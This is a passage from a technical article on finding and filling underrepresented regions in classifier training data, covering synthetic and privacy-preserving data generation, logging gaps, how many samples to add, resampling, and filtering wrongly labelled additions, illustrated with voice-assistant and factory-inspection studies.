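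However, scarcity also makes those errors harder to detect. Ba and colleagues prove that if the real data do not cover a direction in the input space at all, synthetic labels alone are not enough to distinguish the correct pattern from a systematic error. If a generator labels every "get me" request from the kitchen as shopping, it is impossible to tell from the training data whether these customers always want to buy something. Finding out requires some real labels from the region, so human labelling remains worthwhile even if most of the examples are synthetic.

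In an experiment with mathematics problems, researchers selected 128 synthetic solutions from a pool in which 65 percent were verified as correct. Selecting only for coverage gave an accuracy of 85.2 percent. Accuracy was 87.3 percent when they first used 512 real, labelled problems to predict which solutions would improve the model, then selected for coverage among those solutions.

### When engineers may not read the requests

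Privacy rules can prevent both annotation and retrieval. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, a system that builds synthetic queries from aggregate statistics for a Microsoft productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users.

1. Inside the protected environment, software describes each query by 21 properties, such as intent, tone, subject and length. A language model determines 17 of them. Only these descriptions leave the environment.
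2. The system counts how often each value occurs and how often each pair of values occurs together.
3. It draws new descriptions from these counts. To do so, it links the properties in a tree, joining those that depend on each other most, and draws each value given the value before it in the tree. This avoids odd combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone.
4. A language model writes a query to fit each description.

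An alignment score compares a dataset's properties with those of production queries. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for a match no better than chance. For requests to create Excel files, a hand-assembled test set scored 0.284. Synthetic data scored 0.917, or 0.897 if the system generating it drew each property independently. The synthetic scores are high partly because the system draws from the same statistics that the score checks, but the hand-assembled set's low score is still informative. The assistant's average accuracy rating fell from 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-assembled set to 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the hand-assembled set had probably overstated the assistant's accuracy.

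The queries also read fairly naturally. Another language model distinguished them from human queries with only 54 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When given a list of typical signs, it reached 65 percent, mainly because it recognised the typos and mixed languages in the human queries.

Levit and colleagues use the synthetic queries for evaluation and leave other uses to future work. The main difficulty in using them to fill gaps in training data would be rare kinds of query. When the system described its own synthetic queries, it often labelled rare emotions such as curiosity as "neutral". A completely new kind of request might also fit none of the existing categories and end up under "other".

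Apple uses a different method, which generates synthetic emails without reading any real ones. It sends the embeddings of a large set of synthetic emails to the devices of users who have agreed to take part. Each device picks the synthetic email closest to a few of the user's recent emails and returns an answer with noise deliberately added. Apple learns which synthetic emails are chosen most often overall, and can write variations on them for the next round. The noise that protects users' privacy also hides rare content by design. In a related system for custom emoji, hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. Such methods are therefore better at tracking common topics than at finding small underrepresented regions.

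### Logs that record only what a model let through

All these methods rely on a sample or summary of production data. For a voice assistant, those data include only requests that the wake-word detector caught, so they underrepresent the conditions in which it misses requests most often. Suppose kitchen noise makes the detector miss 80 percent of kitchen requests but only 5 percent of others. If kitchen requests make up 12 percent of the requests customers make, they make up only 2.8 percent of the log. With a training share of 1 percent, their cluster gets a weight of 2.8 instead of 12.

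The errors missing from a company's data depend on what it records. Sigtia, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-task Learning for Voice Trigger Detection*, explain that Apple's servers received only audio that had already triggered the device, so Apple could not measure the false reject rate for customers. *Training Keyword Spotting Models on Non-IID Data with Federated Learning* (2020) describes the opposite gap at Google, which did not log false accepts and had to train on substitute data.

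Banks see whether people repay a loan only if they grant it, which is an example of what statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases that are always screened out never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them.

Lenders often use "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from the known ones (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that an earlier empirical test found its assumptions hold only under narrow conditions. The paper's own method is to follow up rejected cases directly, in a trading system where prices remain visible whether or not a trade goes ahead.

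Developers of voice assistants need to record some of the audio the assistants would normally reject. Sigtia and colleagues gave 42 employees a device to use at home for two weeks. It saved audio well below the usual threshold, and the employees reviewed their own recordings. Error rates were generally much higher than in a structured test with prompted commands, even though that test included loud music. The homes had more spontaneous speech, changing background noise and a wider range of voices, including children's.

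In *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training*, Hard, Partridge and colleagues (2022) collected such data on a larger scale at Google. With users' permission, phones stored audio that had activated the assistant and up to 20 clips a day that had nearly activated it. The audio stayed on the phones, where a teacher model labelled it and training took place.

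To find out when labels were reliable, 117 people listened to their own recordings and labelled 11,908 clips. If a larger model on the server had also accepted a clip, it contained the wake word 99 percent of the time. If the phone had rejected a clip and the user had not tried again, it lacked the wake word 91 percent of the time. Keeping only clips that met conditions like these removed 60 percent of the training data.

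Near misses still leave out anything the detector confidently rejects, whether correctly or not. Hard and colleagues partly filled this gap by also training on server data, such as audio from YouTube videos and recordings bought from vendors. In a live test, an indirect measure of false accepts fell by 19 to 23 percent, with no clear change in correct activations. Where privacy rules allow it, logging a small random share of all rejected inputs is a more direct remedy. If a team logs 1 percent of them and counts each one 100 times, the cluster weights will reflect what customers say, including speech the detector rejects.

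## Deciding how many samples to add and how to retrain

In the earlier three-cluster example, the training set has 6,000 requests in cluster A, 3,500 in B and 500 in C, or 60, 35 and 5 percent. The production shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The number of new samples the team needs depends on whether it wants to match the production shares in all three clusters or only fix the shortage in C.

### From shares to sample counts

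Suppose the team wants to match the production shares exactly without deleting any samples. The 6,000 requests in A then have to make up 40 percent of the new training set, so the new set needs 6,000 / 0.4 = 15,000 requests. B and C should each have 30 percent of those, or 4,500, so B needs 1,000 new samples and C needs 4,000.

The cluster with the lowest weight determines how large the training set must be, so exact matching can require impractically many new samples. If 1,000 training requests concern a discontinued service that now gets 0.5 percent of traffic, the training set would have to grow to 200,000 requests to match that share. It makes more sense to drop most of the 1,000 requests or accept that their share is too high.

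If the team only wants to raise C to 30 percent, it needs x new samples, where

(500 + x) / (10,000 + x) = 0.3

This gives x = 2,500 / 0.7, or about 3,571. B's share then falls from 35 to 25.8 percent, so B becomes slightly underrepresented.

The cluster weight does not give either number directly. C has a weight of 6. Adding 2,500 requests to its existing 500 makes six times as many but raises its share only to 24 percent, because the additions also enlarge the total. Multiplying by 6 gives the right share, 30 percent, only if the total stays at 10,000, with A cut to 4,000 requests and B to 3,000. Two clusters with the same weight can also need very different numbers of samples. At a weight of 12, raising the kitchen requests from 1 to 12 percent of a 10,000-request training set takes 1,250 new samples, while raising a rarer kind of request from 0.1 to 1.2 percent takes 111.

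### Repeating old samples

Upsampling changes each cluster's share of the training set without new labels. Garrido Ramas and colleagues turn each cluster weight into a number of copies. A request with a weight of 2.3 appears twice, and a third time with 30 percent probability. A request with a weight of 0.67 is kept with 67 percent probability.

To test this, Garrido Ramas and colleagues biased the SNIPS and SLURP datasets by removing 80 percent of the requests for some intents and mixing in machine-labeled requests from the other dataset. They then trained a BERT classifier on the resampled data and averaged ten runs. Resampling with k-means weights reduced the share of requests assigned the wrong intent from 15.4 to 14.6 percent on SLURP and from 1.64 to 1.57 percent on SNIPS. Resampling whole intents to match their estimated production frequencies reduced it less, to 15.0 percent on SLURP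 and 1.61 percent on SNIPS.

On a commercial voice assistant, resampling reduced intent errors by 4.63 percent and requests with any error by 1.99 percent, compared with training on the original data. Intent errors fell most in home automation (13.8 percent) and to-do lists (12.3 percent). These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but repetition may not be the main cause. In the public tests, requests from the other dataset probably had low weights, so resampling would have removed many of them. The team also did not compare repeating the remaining requests with restoring the deleted ones, which would have shown how much new samples help compared with copies.

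Copying a request increases its weight in the average loss but adds no new wording. The cluster of general weather questions had a weight of 12, and training made four passes over the data, so the classifier processed each of those questions about 48 times. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki et al., 2026) cites earlier work on training language models which found that up to about four repetitions were as good as new data, with diminishing returns after that. The limit may be different for a small classifier, but 48 is far above four.

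In their own experiments, they also used short trial runs to look for the best proportions of a small, high-quality dataset and a large amount of web text. These trials repeated the small dataset less often than the full run would, which made a high share of it look better than it was. For their largest model, the shortest trial missed the best proportion by 85 percentage points. The error was 10 points when they shrank both datasets along with the trial to keep the number of repetitions the same. A team that tests a mix on a tenth of its data should likewise use only a tenth of the requests from C.

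### Capping the weights

Large weights also make training less stable, because a few requests then have a large influence on the result. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size for the three clusters is about 4,300. If individual losses vary equally in each cluster, the 10,000 weighted requests estimate the production loss only as precisely as 4,300 requests drawn from production. Most of the reduction from 10,000 comes from the 500 requests with a weight of 6.

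Capping the weights at 3 makes the estimate more precise by raising the effective sample size to about 7,400, but it leaves part of the mismatch in place because C then counts for only 17.6 percent of the training data instead of 30. No formula gives the best cap for every model, so it makes sense to try several and compare them on held-out production requests.

New samples avoid this trade-off. Rolf and colleagues prove that if a group's weight is too high, a training set with more examples of that group and a lower weight gives a loss estimate with the same expected value and less variance. In their experiments, heavier weights helped most when a group had almost no training examples. Heavier weights had little effect on two random-forest models and made a book-review classifier worse.

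### Diminishing returns

Each new sample also helps less than the one before. In the scaling formula introduced earlier, the part of a group's loss that depends on its own samples is σ² · n_g^(−p), where n_g is the number of samples from that group. Suppose that for kitchen requests σ² = 2 and p = 0.5, and the rest of the error rate is a constant 5 percent. If 120,000 of a million monthly requests are about the kitchen, each batch of labels prevents the following number of errors:

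| Kitchen samples in training | Error rate | New labels since previous row | Errors prevented per month, per new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | – | – |
| 400 | 15% | 300 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 10% | 1,200 | 5 |
| 6,400 | 7.5% | 4,800 | 0.6 |

Halving the part that depends on kitchen samples takes four times as many of them when p is 0.5, but 32 times as many when p is 0.2. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to two groups in each of five datasets and got values of p from about 0.02 to 0.54, mostly below 0.25, so returns can diminish much faster than in the table.

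*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a similar term for a simple linear model, in which part of the loss on each kind of data depends only on the number of samples of that kind. It also includes a term for the model's limited capacity, which is split among the different kinds of data. Adding kitchen requests could therefore make a small model worse at other requests, an effect that Rolf and colleagues' formula does not account for.

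### Why matching production need not be best

For a training set of fixed size, the best mix is the one where an extra sample would reduce the overall production loss by the same amount whichever group it came from. Otherwise, swapping a sample from one group for a sample from another would improve the model. With the formula above, Rolf and colleagues show that this happens when

training share of g ∝ (production share of g × σ²)^(1 / (p + 1))

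The exponent is less than 1, which brings the shares closer together. If σ is the same for every group, small groups should get more than their production share.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) explains the result with an exam that is 90 percent European history and 10 percent Chinese history. A student who matches study time to the exam spends 90 percent of it on European history. But if the error rate in each subject is inversely proportional to study time (p = 1), the best split is 75 to 25, which reduces the expected error by 20 percent. If learning is slower (p = 0.5), the best split is about 81 to 19, and the error falls by only about 3 percent. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) had already shown that training on the test distribution is not always best. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*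 (2026) finds further cases in regression.

Under this rule, B and C should end up with the same number of requests if they also have the same σ, because their production shares are equal. The first 3,000 new samples should all go to C, bringing it level with B at 3,500, and any further samples should be split equally between the two. With a budget of 5,000 samples, this gives B 1,000 and C 4,000, as in the first calculation. With a budget of 2,000, the team should add all of them to C instead of giving B a fifth.

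For the kitchen requests, the best mix differs from an exact match to production. Kitchen requests make up 12 percent of production, but if we treat all other requests as one group with the same σ, the best training share for the kitchen is 27 percent when p = 1 and 16 percent when p = 0.2. In the second case, going from 12 to 16 percent lowers the part of the kitchen loss that depends on kitchen samples by almost 6 percent, but it lowers the corresponding part of the overall loss by only about 0.2 percent. Matching production is therefore close enough if the team cares about overall accuracy, but a team that cares about the kitchen in particular has reason to raise the kitchen share above 12 percent.

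In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, overall loss likewise barely changed over a wide range of mixes, while the losses of individual groups changed considerably. But overall loss rose sharply on one image dataset when a group made up less than 10 percent of the training examples.

The rule does not make extra samples useful for ambiguous requests. If most of the added kitchen requests are about shopping, the team has to recheck the acceptance threshold after retraining.

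### Estimating where samples help most

In practice, σ and p are unknown, so a team has to estimate them. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) trains models on samples of different sizes and fits a learning curve for each region. It then calculates how to spend a fixed budget to reduce both the average loss and the differences in loss between regions.

In Tae and Whang's toy example, two regions of equal size have losses of 5 and 3, and the second region's learning curve is almost flat. The whole budget goes to the first region, whose loss falls to 2. Collecting equal amounts for both would waste half the budget. If the regions were unequal in size, adding samples to make them equal would also waste some of those samples. Because samples for one region can also affect the loss in others, they collect data in batches and update the curves after each batch. They report lower losses and smaller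 differences in loss between regions than with simpler rules, even when the curves are unreliable.

A simpler version needs only the slope of each curve. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025), a robotics paper, estimates each slope by dividing the predicted improvement from K more demonstrations by K. The whole budget can go to the conditions with the steepest slopes, or it can be split in proportion to the slopes.

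Learning curves fitted to small samples can be badly wrong. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, split evenly between two genres, and used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower loss for the worse-off genre than equal shares or the genres' shares in production did, without raising the overall loss. But when they repeated the experiment with ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0 to 82 percent for a training set of 40,000, compared with almost 0 to 4 percent for a set of 5,000. Alloula and colleagues also found such fits unstable and used straight lines instead. A pilot may be able to guide the next batch, but it is a poor basis for planning a training set eight times its size.

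Evidence is mixed on whether elaborate allocation rules are worthwhile. *MixMin* (2025) combines results from different chemical tests to predict whether substances are toxic to cells. With 10 sources, the optimised mix did about as well as the natural proportions, but its advantage grew as the number of sources increased. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares three rules that adjust the shares of mathematics, logic and science problems while a language model trains. Over 12 runs, equal fixed shares gave an average score of 49.0 and the three rules gave 49.2 to 49.6, but every 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Neither test involved a classifier with a thinly covered region, where the gains could be larger. With only a few regions, a simple rule is still a reasonable starting point.

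### Targeted and random additions in a study of tumour cells

Husseini-Wüsthoff, Riethdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-based human-in-the-loop strategy*, directly compared adding targeted samples with adding random ones. They classified images of cells from the blood of breast cancer patients as tumour cells or other cells. They trained an encoder on about a million unlabelled images, clustered the embeddings and measured the classifier's F1 score in each of five clusters.

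One simulation resembles the shortage in C. The researchers kept only 20 percent of the training examples in one cluster and 80 percent in the others. They then either restored that cluster's missing examples in four rounds or added the same number of examples chosen mostly at random. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five runs.

| Cluster with the shortage | Measured on | Before | Targeted additions | Random additions |
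|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest cluster | That cluster | 0.432 | 0.492 | 0.456 |
| Weakest cluster | All test cells | 0.919 | 0.921 | 0.919 |
| Largest cluster | That cluster | 0.799 | 0.852 | 0.809 |
| Largest cluster | All test cells | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.916 |

For the weakest cluster, the overall difference between targeted and random additions was only 0.002, no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Even the difference within the cluster is uncertain, because the standard deviations there were 0.056 for targeted additions and 0.109 for random ones. The results for the largest cluster are more convincing. Random selection was also at a disadvantage, since it could draw on only a fifth of the examples missing from the affected cluster.

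Targeting mattered much more when labels were scarce everywhere. In another simulation, the classifier started with 100 labelled cells and received 100 more in each of four rounds. Husseini-Wüsthoff and colleagues set each cluster's share of the new labels in proportion to 1 minus its F1 score, so a cluster with a score of 0.5 got five times as many as one with 0.9. The overall F1 score rose from 0.849 to 0.911 with targeting and to 0.896 with random selection. In the weakest cluster, it rose from 0.107 to 0.635 with targeting and to 0.260 with random selection. Random selection needed about 500 more labels on average to reach the same overall score, which would take an expert roughly 25 minutes to provide.

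They also tested the method with a human expert, starting from the full training set. The expert looked through cells from the weakest cluster that the classifier had rejected and found 32 tumour cells. Adding these cells raised the cluster's score from 0.524 to 0.661 and the overall score from 0.923 to 0.930, while a similar random search gave 0.578 and 0.926. The improvement is striking for only 32 samples, but it could be smaller for new patients because the researchers identified the weakest cluster using the same test patients on whom they measured the improvement.

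### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

Once the team has its samples, it can start again from a general pretrained model and train it on all the old and new examples. Garrido Ramas and colleagues trained BERT on their resampled data in this way. This approach takes the most computation, but the old examples stay in the training data, so the model is less likely to get worse on them.

Fine-tuning the deployed classifier on the new samples alone takes less compute but is riskier. If the team fine-tunes on 4,000 requests from C, mistakes in A and B no longer affect the training loss, and accuracy there can fall. Mixing in old requests reduces this risk. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests this on a language model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning, drawing up to 5 percent of the training data from an earlier stage. Every mix lowered the loss on held-out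 data from the earlier stage, whereas training in separate stages raised it. The mixes reduced accuracy in mathematics only slightly, but accuracy in coding fell as the share of earlier data rose.

Mixing in a few percent of old data may be enough to prevent forgetting, but the mix won't match the shares in production. For C to make up 30 percent of the fine-tuning data, the team would have to mix its 4,000 new samples with about 9,300 old requests from A and B, which is nearly all of them. Fine-tuning on that much data saves little compute unless it needs fewer passes than full retraining.

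Keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the final classifier, as in the tumour-cell study, takes the least computation, so a team can retrain after every batch of labels. However, this works only if the encoder already separates the cases that the classifier confuses. Alloula and colleagues found that changing a group's share of the training data affected the group's loss up to ten times as much when they trained the whole network as when they trained only the last layer. If new samples barely help while the encoder is fixed, the team should try training the whole model before concluding that the samples are useless.

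Removing old data can help too. In a skin image collection examined by Rolf and colleagues, one source supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that source out raised the AUC on images from the other sources from 0.890 to 0.905. But Garrido Ramas and colleagues warn that fitting a model to current traffic may harm groups who don't use the assistant much now, so it is better to keep the removed examples on file and restore them when those customers return.

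### When to stop adding samples

The simplest reason to stop adding samples is that the next batch costs more than the errors it would prevent. In the kitchen example, each of the last 4,800 labels prevents 0.6 errors a month, so whether they are worth buying depends on what an error costs and how long the model will stay in use. By that point, labeling samples from another region may also offer a better return.

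The target may also be out of reach. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) fits a learning curve with a maximum accuracy to a pilot sample of medical images, then estimates whether a target is feasible and how many labels it would need. If the curve levels off at 92 percent, adding more similar samples will not bring the model to 95 percent. These estimates are as fragile as other learning-curve estimates, so the team should update them after each batch and check whether the remaining errors come from ambiguous requests.

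Small gains are also hard to detect. With 400 labelled kitchen requests for testing and an error rate of 10 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The expected improvement in the last row of the table is only 2.5 points, so one disappointing result would not prove that the samples had stopped helping. Before buying another 4,800 training labels, the team would do better to spend some of that money on a larger test set.

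## How wrongly labelled additions do harm, and how to filter them

The teacher model is likely to mislabel more requests in an underrepresented region than elsewhere, because its own training data may hardly cover that region. The region also has few correctly labelled examples to outweigh those mistakes. Adding 400 wrong labels to 100,000 correct ones for music requests will barely change the classifier, but in a new region the same 400 may be a tenth of its training examples.

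### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

Suppose a team adds 4,000 kitchen requests, all about shopping, to a training set that has none. The teacher labels 3,600 correctly and 400 as "not shopping". The harm depends on where the 400 errors fall and on the classifier's threshold.

If the errors are spread evenly, every kind of kitchen request has the wrong label 10 percent of the time. A classifier that fits these labels well gives the requests a score of about 0.9 instead of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, it still accepts them all. But a company might set the threshold at 0.95 if the assistant places orders without asking for confirmation, and the classifier would then reject almost every kitchen order.

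Now suppose that all 400 errors fall among 600 requests like "put milk on the kitchen list", which the teacher confuses with to-do list requests. Two thirds of the labels for these requests are wrong, so the score drops to about 0.33 and the classifier rejects the requests at either threshold. The other 3,400 requests have only correct labels and score close to 1.

| Where the 400 errors fall | Score for shopping | FRR in the region at 0.5 | FRR in the region at 0.95 |
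|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all 4,000 | 0.9 | 0% | 100% |
| In a pocket of 600 | 0.33 in the pocket, 1 elsewhere | 15% | 15% |

The table assumes the classifier reproduces the label frequencies exactly. Concentrated errors do more harm at the 0.5 threshold, and scattered errors do more at 0.95. Adding just over 200 correctly labelled requests from the pocket would raise its score above 0.5, but raising the scattered case above 0.95 would take more than 4,000.

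These errors all raise the false reject rate, because they teach the classifier to reject shopping requests. The opposite errors raise the false accept rate. If the teacher labels "how long do I boil an egg?" as shopping, the classifier learns to accept cooking questions. A teacher that makes both kinds of mistake can raise both rates.

### Why random errors are easier to tolerate

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains a result that goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Suppose every label has the same probability η of being wrong, and η is less than one half. A classifier with a true error rate of R then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

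η + R × (1 − 2η)

With 10 percent label noise (η = 0.1), a classifier with a true error rate of 5 percent disagrees with about 14 percent of the noisy labels, and one with a true error rate of 10 percent disagrees with about 18 percent. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, so picking the one that best fits the noisy labels works if there are enough examples. The standard guarantee requires more examples by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2η)², which is about 1.6 for 10 percent noise and 25 for 40 percent.

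This reasoning fails when errors cluster. Diochnos warns that pseudo-labels can be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the input space, because the model that assigned them may have a systematic bias there. The survey also describes an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Flipping slightly more than half of the labels in a region makes the best-fitting rule wrong throughout it. By the same arithmetic, 400 wrong labels could reverse the decision for a region of almost 800 requests.

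Experiments on text show a similar contrast. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) replaced 70 percent of the labels in a collection of news articles with random wrong ones, and BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10 percent. The small drop is less surprising given that the correct label was still the most common within each topic. There were four topics, and 30 percent of the articles on each kept the correct label, while about 23 percent got each of the three wrong ones.

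They also trained BERT on Hausa news texts labelled by simple rules. One rule assigned a text to the topic "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35 percent lower than with clean labels. The Hausa dataset had only about 2,000 training texts, compared with 108,000 for the other collection, so its size may have contributed to the drop. But when a rule makes the same mistake whenever a certain word appears, the model can also learn that mistake.

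This matters for filtering because wrong labels are commonly found by looking for examples that the model fits poorly. The model's loss separated correct labels from wrong ones with an AUC above 0.9 when the errors were random, but the AUC was much lower when they were rule-based. Zhu and colleagues also tested four noisy-label methods, and the best of them beat ordinary training by less than 4 percent with random errors and less than 1.5 percent with rule-based ones. In ordinary training, they stopped when validation accuracy peaked, before BERT began to memorise the wrong labels. This worked even though the validation labels were noisy too.

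A teacher's mistakes probably resemble the rule-based errors more than the random ones. According to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), difficult, ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to get wrong labels. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that language models' labelling errors recur on the same examples, so asking the same model again may not help. The trained classifier was often uncertain about these examples anyway, which the paper suggests may limit the overall damage. That is plausible for ambiguous requests. If 70 percent of "get me" requests concern shopping, reversing the classifier's decision raises the error rate from 30 to 70 percent, whereas for clear requests it would rise from 0 to 100 percent.

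### What the filter contributed at Amazon

Le and colleagues added training samples for two commercial voice assistants, and the error rate fell only when they both chose the samples by cluster weight and filtered the labels. The table shows the percentage change in semantic error rate for retrieved requests, relative to a model without added samples. It includes the two results given earlier and the result without a filter.

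| Version | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster weights and filter | −4.59 | −1.74 |
| Random selection instead of cluster weights | +1.26 | +0.46 |
| No filter | +3.28 | +1.52 |

Leaving out the filter did more damage than leaving out the cluster weights. In German, it turned an improvement of 4.59 percent into a loss of 3.28 percent. Adding samples from the right regions can therefore still make a model worse if the wrongly labelled ones are not filtered out.

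The filter compares a teacher model, trained on all the data for the full number of passes, with a student model, trained on less data for fewer passes. The teacher labels the intent and details of each request, and the filter keeps the request only if the student gives every label a probability above 0.5. Averaging the probabilities instead could let a wrong detail through when the other labels are easy. For example, if the student gives the intent 0.9 and two details 0.95 and 0.3, the average is 0.72, but the filter discards the request because 0.3 is below the threshold.

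The team used a deliberately lenient cut-off of 0.5 in every experiment, because a filter that kept only the most confident labels would add little new information. But the two models probably have similar gaps because their training data is similar. If a phrase like "the kitchen list" is missing from both training sets, both models may well give it the same wrong label.

The filter had a similar effect on generated requests for two public datasets. The wrong labels here come from word replacements that change a request's meaning. The table shows error rates in percent.

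| Training data | ATIS, any mistake | ATIS, wrong intent | SLURP, any mistake | SLURP, wrong intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 11.7 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 17.1 |
| Generated requests, unfiltered | 12.7 | 7.0 | 40.0 | 17.7 |
| Generated requests, filtered | 9.0 | 1.8 | 34.0 | 15.7 |

Adding the generated requests without filtering more than doubled intent errors on ATIS, although Le and colleagues describe the effect as a slight degradation. The unfiltered requests outnumbered the real ones several times over, so some of the harm may have come from their number rather than from wrong labels. Le and colleagues did not compare the filter with discarding the same number of requests at random, which would have separated the effect of number from that of wrong labels.

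Khaki and colleagues give this problem much less attention. They labelled their additions with a large model that used information the deployed model doesn't have, such as the customer's previous conversations. This is a sensible choice of teacher because the extra information can settle cases that the text alone leaves open. But they do not report how many of its labels were wrong, and they describe no filter. Their closing discussion recommends adding the samples that cause the drift back to the training data, without mentioning label noise. They tested the resulting model on a set containing only false accepts. Training on requests that the teacher wrongly labelled "reject" would tend to improve the score on such a set, so the reported gain is weak evidence that the labels were right.

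### A two-stage filter for factory inspection

In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) counted how many wrong labels get past a filter. They used two image classifiers that inspect factory products, one for bad prints on popsicle sticks and the other for defects in glass bottles, each trained on about 1,000 images. They then collected 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the classifiers did badly. Each classifier labelled the new images of its own product.

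The filter has two stages.

1. **Confidence.** Rescale the classifier's scores so that they match its accuracy on validation images. Find the lowest cut-off at which the remaining validation images reach an F1 score of 95 percent, and discard production images below it. The cut-off was 0.79 for sticks and 0.58 for bottles.
2. **Novelty.** Represent each image by an embedding and a summary of its colours. Train an isolation forest, an algorithm that detects outliers, on the original images, and discard production images that differ too much from them. The researchers tuned this stage to accept slightly blurred, brightened or sharpened copies of the original images and reject heavily altered ones.

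Accepting an image here means keeping it for training. The paper reports "true acceptance" and "false acceptance" as shares of all production images, so they can't be compared with a classifier's false acceptance rate (FAR). The table shows them in percent.

| Label and outcome | Sticks, confidence only | Sticks, both stages | Bottles, confidence only | Bottles, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
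| Correct, kept (true acceptance) | 65.7 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 31.4 |
| Wrong, kept (false acceptance) | 16.6 | 8.9 | 30.5 | 5.5 |
| Wrong, discarded | 7.1 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 27.3 |
| Correct, discarded | 10.6 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 35.9 |

For bottles, filtering by confidence alone caught 41 percent of the wrong labels on validation images but only 7 percent on production images, because the classifier was just as confident about images unlike any it had seen. With the novelty stage added, the filter removed 83 percent of the wrong labels for bottles and 63 percent for sticks.

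Abbassi and colleagues summarise this as keeping less than 9 percent of wrong labels, which is easy to misread because the 8.9 and 5.5 percent are shares of all images. In both factories, about 15 percent of the images that the filter kept had wrong labels. The filter also discarded about a third of the correctly labelled stick images and more than half of the correctly labelled bottle images.

They then fine-tuned each classifier on the new images, with and without the filter. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

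| Classifier | Sticks, original images | Sticks, production | Bottles, original images | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tuned, no filter | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuned, both stages | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

The additions made the bottle classifier worse on both old and new images without the filter, and slightly better on both with it. The stick classifier gained 14 points on production images but lost 5 on the original ones, although the paper's summary says the gains did not compromise the original results. The loss could matter because the new images came from a printer with a damaged ink dispenser. Once someone repairs the dispenser, the prints should look like the originals again, and the old classifier would be the better choice.

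The production scores also come from the same images that supplied the additions, so they don't show how well the classifiers would do on later images.

### When a filter removes what the team is looking for

In the bottle factory, the production images had different lighting from the original ones and included a new kind of defect, an open mark on the body of the bottle. The classifier was little better than random on the new defect. The filter discarded most images of it and kept mainly images in which only the brightness had changed. This protected the classifier from wrong labels but also kept it from learning the defect. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the procedure would not help, because defects unlike the original ones would fail the filter every time.

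A novelty filter of this kind would remove the kitchen requests, which are useful because they differ from the training data. It would be better to compare candidates with the production cluster that the team wants to fill. This can remove stray requests without removing everything new, but it doesn't detect wrong labels.

Confidence filters have a milder form of the same problem. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), the pseudo-labels that passed a confidence cut-off of 0.95 were much more reliable than the rest. But they belonged mostly to easy, distinctive pictures of the sky, few of which showed the mixed clouds that caused many of the remaining errors. Adding these pictures did not consistently improve the classifier, and the paper attributes this mainly to how little new information they contained.

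Examples near the boundary between classes are the most useful for learning where one class ends and another begins, but their pseudo-labels are also the least reliable, so simply keeping more uncertain examples is not a solution. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied images that confidence filters discard. For each image, they divided the distance to the centre of its own class by the distance to the nearest other class. This ratio averaged 0.57 for kept images and 1.01 for discarded ones, so a typical discarded image was about as close to another class as to its own.

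Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on images near the boundary only from 33.3 to 34.2 percent, while the researchers' method raised it to 46.1 percent. In their method, a small additional network proposes a corrected label for each discarded image. During training, the method makes a trial update to the classifier using corrected labels and checks whether the classifier does better on reliable examples. The additional network learns from the outcome which corrections help, and only the most promising images return to the training data.

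Correcting the labels was essential. With one of the training methods tested, the error rate was 39.6 percent when the discarded images were left out, 44.5 percent when selected ones were added back with their original labels, and 38.0 percent when they were added back with corrected labels. The improvement over leaving them out is small compared with the variation between runs, but errors fell in all 30 combinations of dataset and training method. For an underrepresented region, the main weakness is that the method needs reliable examples to judge the corrections. If none come from the kitchen, it may miss a correction that harms kitchen requests.

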